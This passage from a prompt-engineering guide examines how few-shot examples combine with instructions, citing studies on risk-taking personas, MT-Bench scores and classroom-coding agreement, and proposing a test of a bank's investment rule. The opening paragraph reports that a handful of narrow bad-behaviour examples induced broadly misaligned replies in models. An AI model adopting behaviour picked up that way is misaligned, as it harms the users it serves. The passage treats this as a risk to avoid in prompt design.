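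An instruction can also change how strongly the examples affect the model. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area made models behave badly in general. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of replies were misaligned, depending on the model and the area, and as few as two examples could have some effect. Larger models were typically more susceptible. Telling the model to prioritise safety reduced the effect, while telling it to prioritise following the context increased it. The common line "Follow the examples above" also tells the model to prioritise the context. It may help the intended disposition, but it probably also strengthens anything else the examples show.

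### Examples that teach something else

Adding demonstrations to an instruction can lower accuracy even when the two don't contradict each other. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), a language model wrote candidate instructions for 24 small tasks, and the researchers kept those that worked best without examples. Putting these instructions before examples gave better results than the examples alone in 21 tasks. But adding examples to the instruction lowered accuracy in three tasks, including finding rhymes. The chosen instruction for that task led the model to trivial rhymes, while the examples showed non-trivial ones. The loss shrank when the researchers instead chose the instruction by how well it worked with examples.

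Keeping the wording identical in every condition makes a test of a hybrid fair, but the instruction that works best alone may work poorly with a set of demonstrations. One solution is to run the matched conditions first and then add a hybrid whose instruction and demonstrations are tuned together, giving the same amount of tuning to the best instruction alone and the best demonstrations alone. The matched conditions show the effect of combining the two, and the tuned conditions show which prompt to use.

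Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, report a clear case of examples changing behaviour in an unintended way. They gave Llama 3.3 70B increasingly elaborate prompts: the task alone, a persona such as a risk-taker, a request to reason step by step, six examples, and six examples with reasoning. In a lottery task, the model chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of winning n tokens. The two options have the same average value when n is 100. The table shows roughly how large n had to be before the model gambled.

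| Prompt | Prize at which the model starts to gamble |
|---|---|
| Task alone | 125 tokens |
| Risk-taking persona | 20 tokens |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 140 tokens |
| Six examples with reasoning | 97–101 tokens |

The researchers varied how many of the six examples chose the gamble, from none to all, but this made almost no difference. In every case the switching point stayed close to 100, where someone who compares average winnings would switch. This is probably because the model copied the examples' method of reasoning but not their attitude to risk. Examples without the reasoning, or with reasons that express a liking for risk, would test this.

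The same kind of examples worked in the ultimatum game, in which another player offers the model a share of 100 tokens and neither gets anything if the model rejects the offer. The smallest offer the model would take ranged from about 10 to about 40 tokens, depending on the proportion of examples that showed an offer being accepted. The examples may have worked here because deciding whether to accept an unfair offer doesn't involve a calculation that would lead every example to the same answer.

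The study never combines the persona with the examples, so it can't show whether a hybrid would have done better, but it does show where one might. Telling the model to be "barely" risky had no effect, while "slightly" risky made it gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens. The experimenters had no wording that produced a moderate appetite for risk. Combining a persona with examples of someone who starts to gamble at 75 tokens might produce one, just as the strict reviewer's demonstrations can show how strict to be.

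Even the format of the examples can cause unwanted behavior. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) describes a prompt that listed example questions without their answers. Some chat models answered all of the listed questions as well as the user's, and their first-reply score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general chat quality, dropped to 4.29.

### How much room is left, and on which model

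The same paper found that properly answered examples also lowered MT-Bench scores for instruction-tuned models, and more examples lowered them further. The prompt came from work on base models, where it had been useful. A tuned model already answers helpfully, so general examples of helpful answers can only interfere or make its style more like theirs. Rules alone also did some harm, so the problem was not specific to examples.

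Fan and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they asked for creative uses for a brick. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average rating from five judges by 1.52 points. When they also included six example uses that people had rated as highly original, the gain was 1.48, so the examples contributed nothing further. Small differences in these ratings deserve little weight, because a creative persona alone raised them by 0.04 points in one comparison and 0.49 in another. Demonstrations also added nothing to Pu and colleagues' tuned instruction for dialogue on GPT-4.

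Examples can help even when a model's starting score is high. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025) asked six models to label what teachers were doing in classroom transcripts, such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for reasons. One prompt contained the definitions from the manual used to train human coders. Another added all the manual's examples, 3 to 13 per label. The table shows agreement with the human coders as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

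| Model | Definitions | Definitions and examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.57 | +0.19 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.12 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.48 | 0.58 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 0.54 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| o3 | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.01 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro started lowest and gained most, which is consistent with examples mainly helping where there is room to improve. But Opus, GPT-5 and o3 started within 0.02 of one another, and only Opus gained much. GPT-5's result also depends on the measure, since its F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones, rose from 0.53 to 0.59. This was a classification task with right answers, so the sizes of these gains don't carry over to personas. The differences between models may well carry over, so a developer who switches models should test again whether the examples still help.

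### Varying how much the instruction leaves open

In the studies of pupils and classroom labels, the instructions used categories whose boundaries were hard to put into words, and the examples could show where those boundaries lay. Dong and colleagues' role prompts instead named characters that the models probably knew already and described them at some length. Underspecified instructions would explain why examples helped only in the first two studies, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures.

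The bank could test this explanation directly by comparing its full rule, which describes both sides of the boundary, with two vaguer ones:

> 1. Be careful with questions about investments.
> 2. Do not recommend investments.

The experiment would test each of the three versions of the rule with the six exchanges and with six neutral ones of the same length, and score the balance between the two refusal rates. If the original exchanges mainly fill in what the rule leaves out, they should help most with the vaguest version and hardly at all with the full one. If they help equally with all three, they must add something that a fuller description doesn't, such as a form of reply that the model can copy.

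The test also needs a version with the full rule stated twice, in different words, followed by the neutral exchanges. If this version does as well as the full rule with the real exchanges, the gain comes from emphasis. Repeating the rule is then the better choice, because it uses fewer tokens and adds no replies from which the model could learn something unintended.
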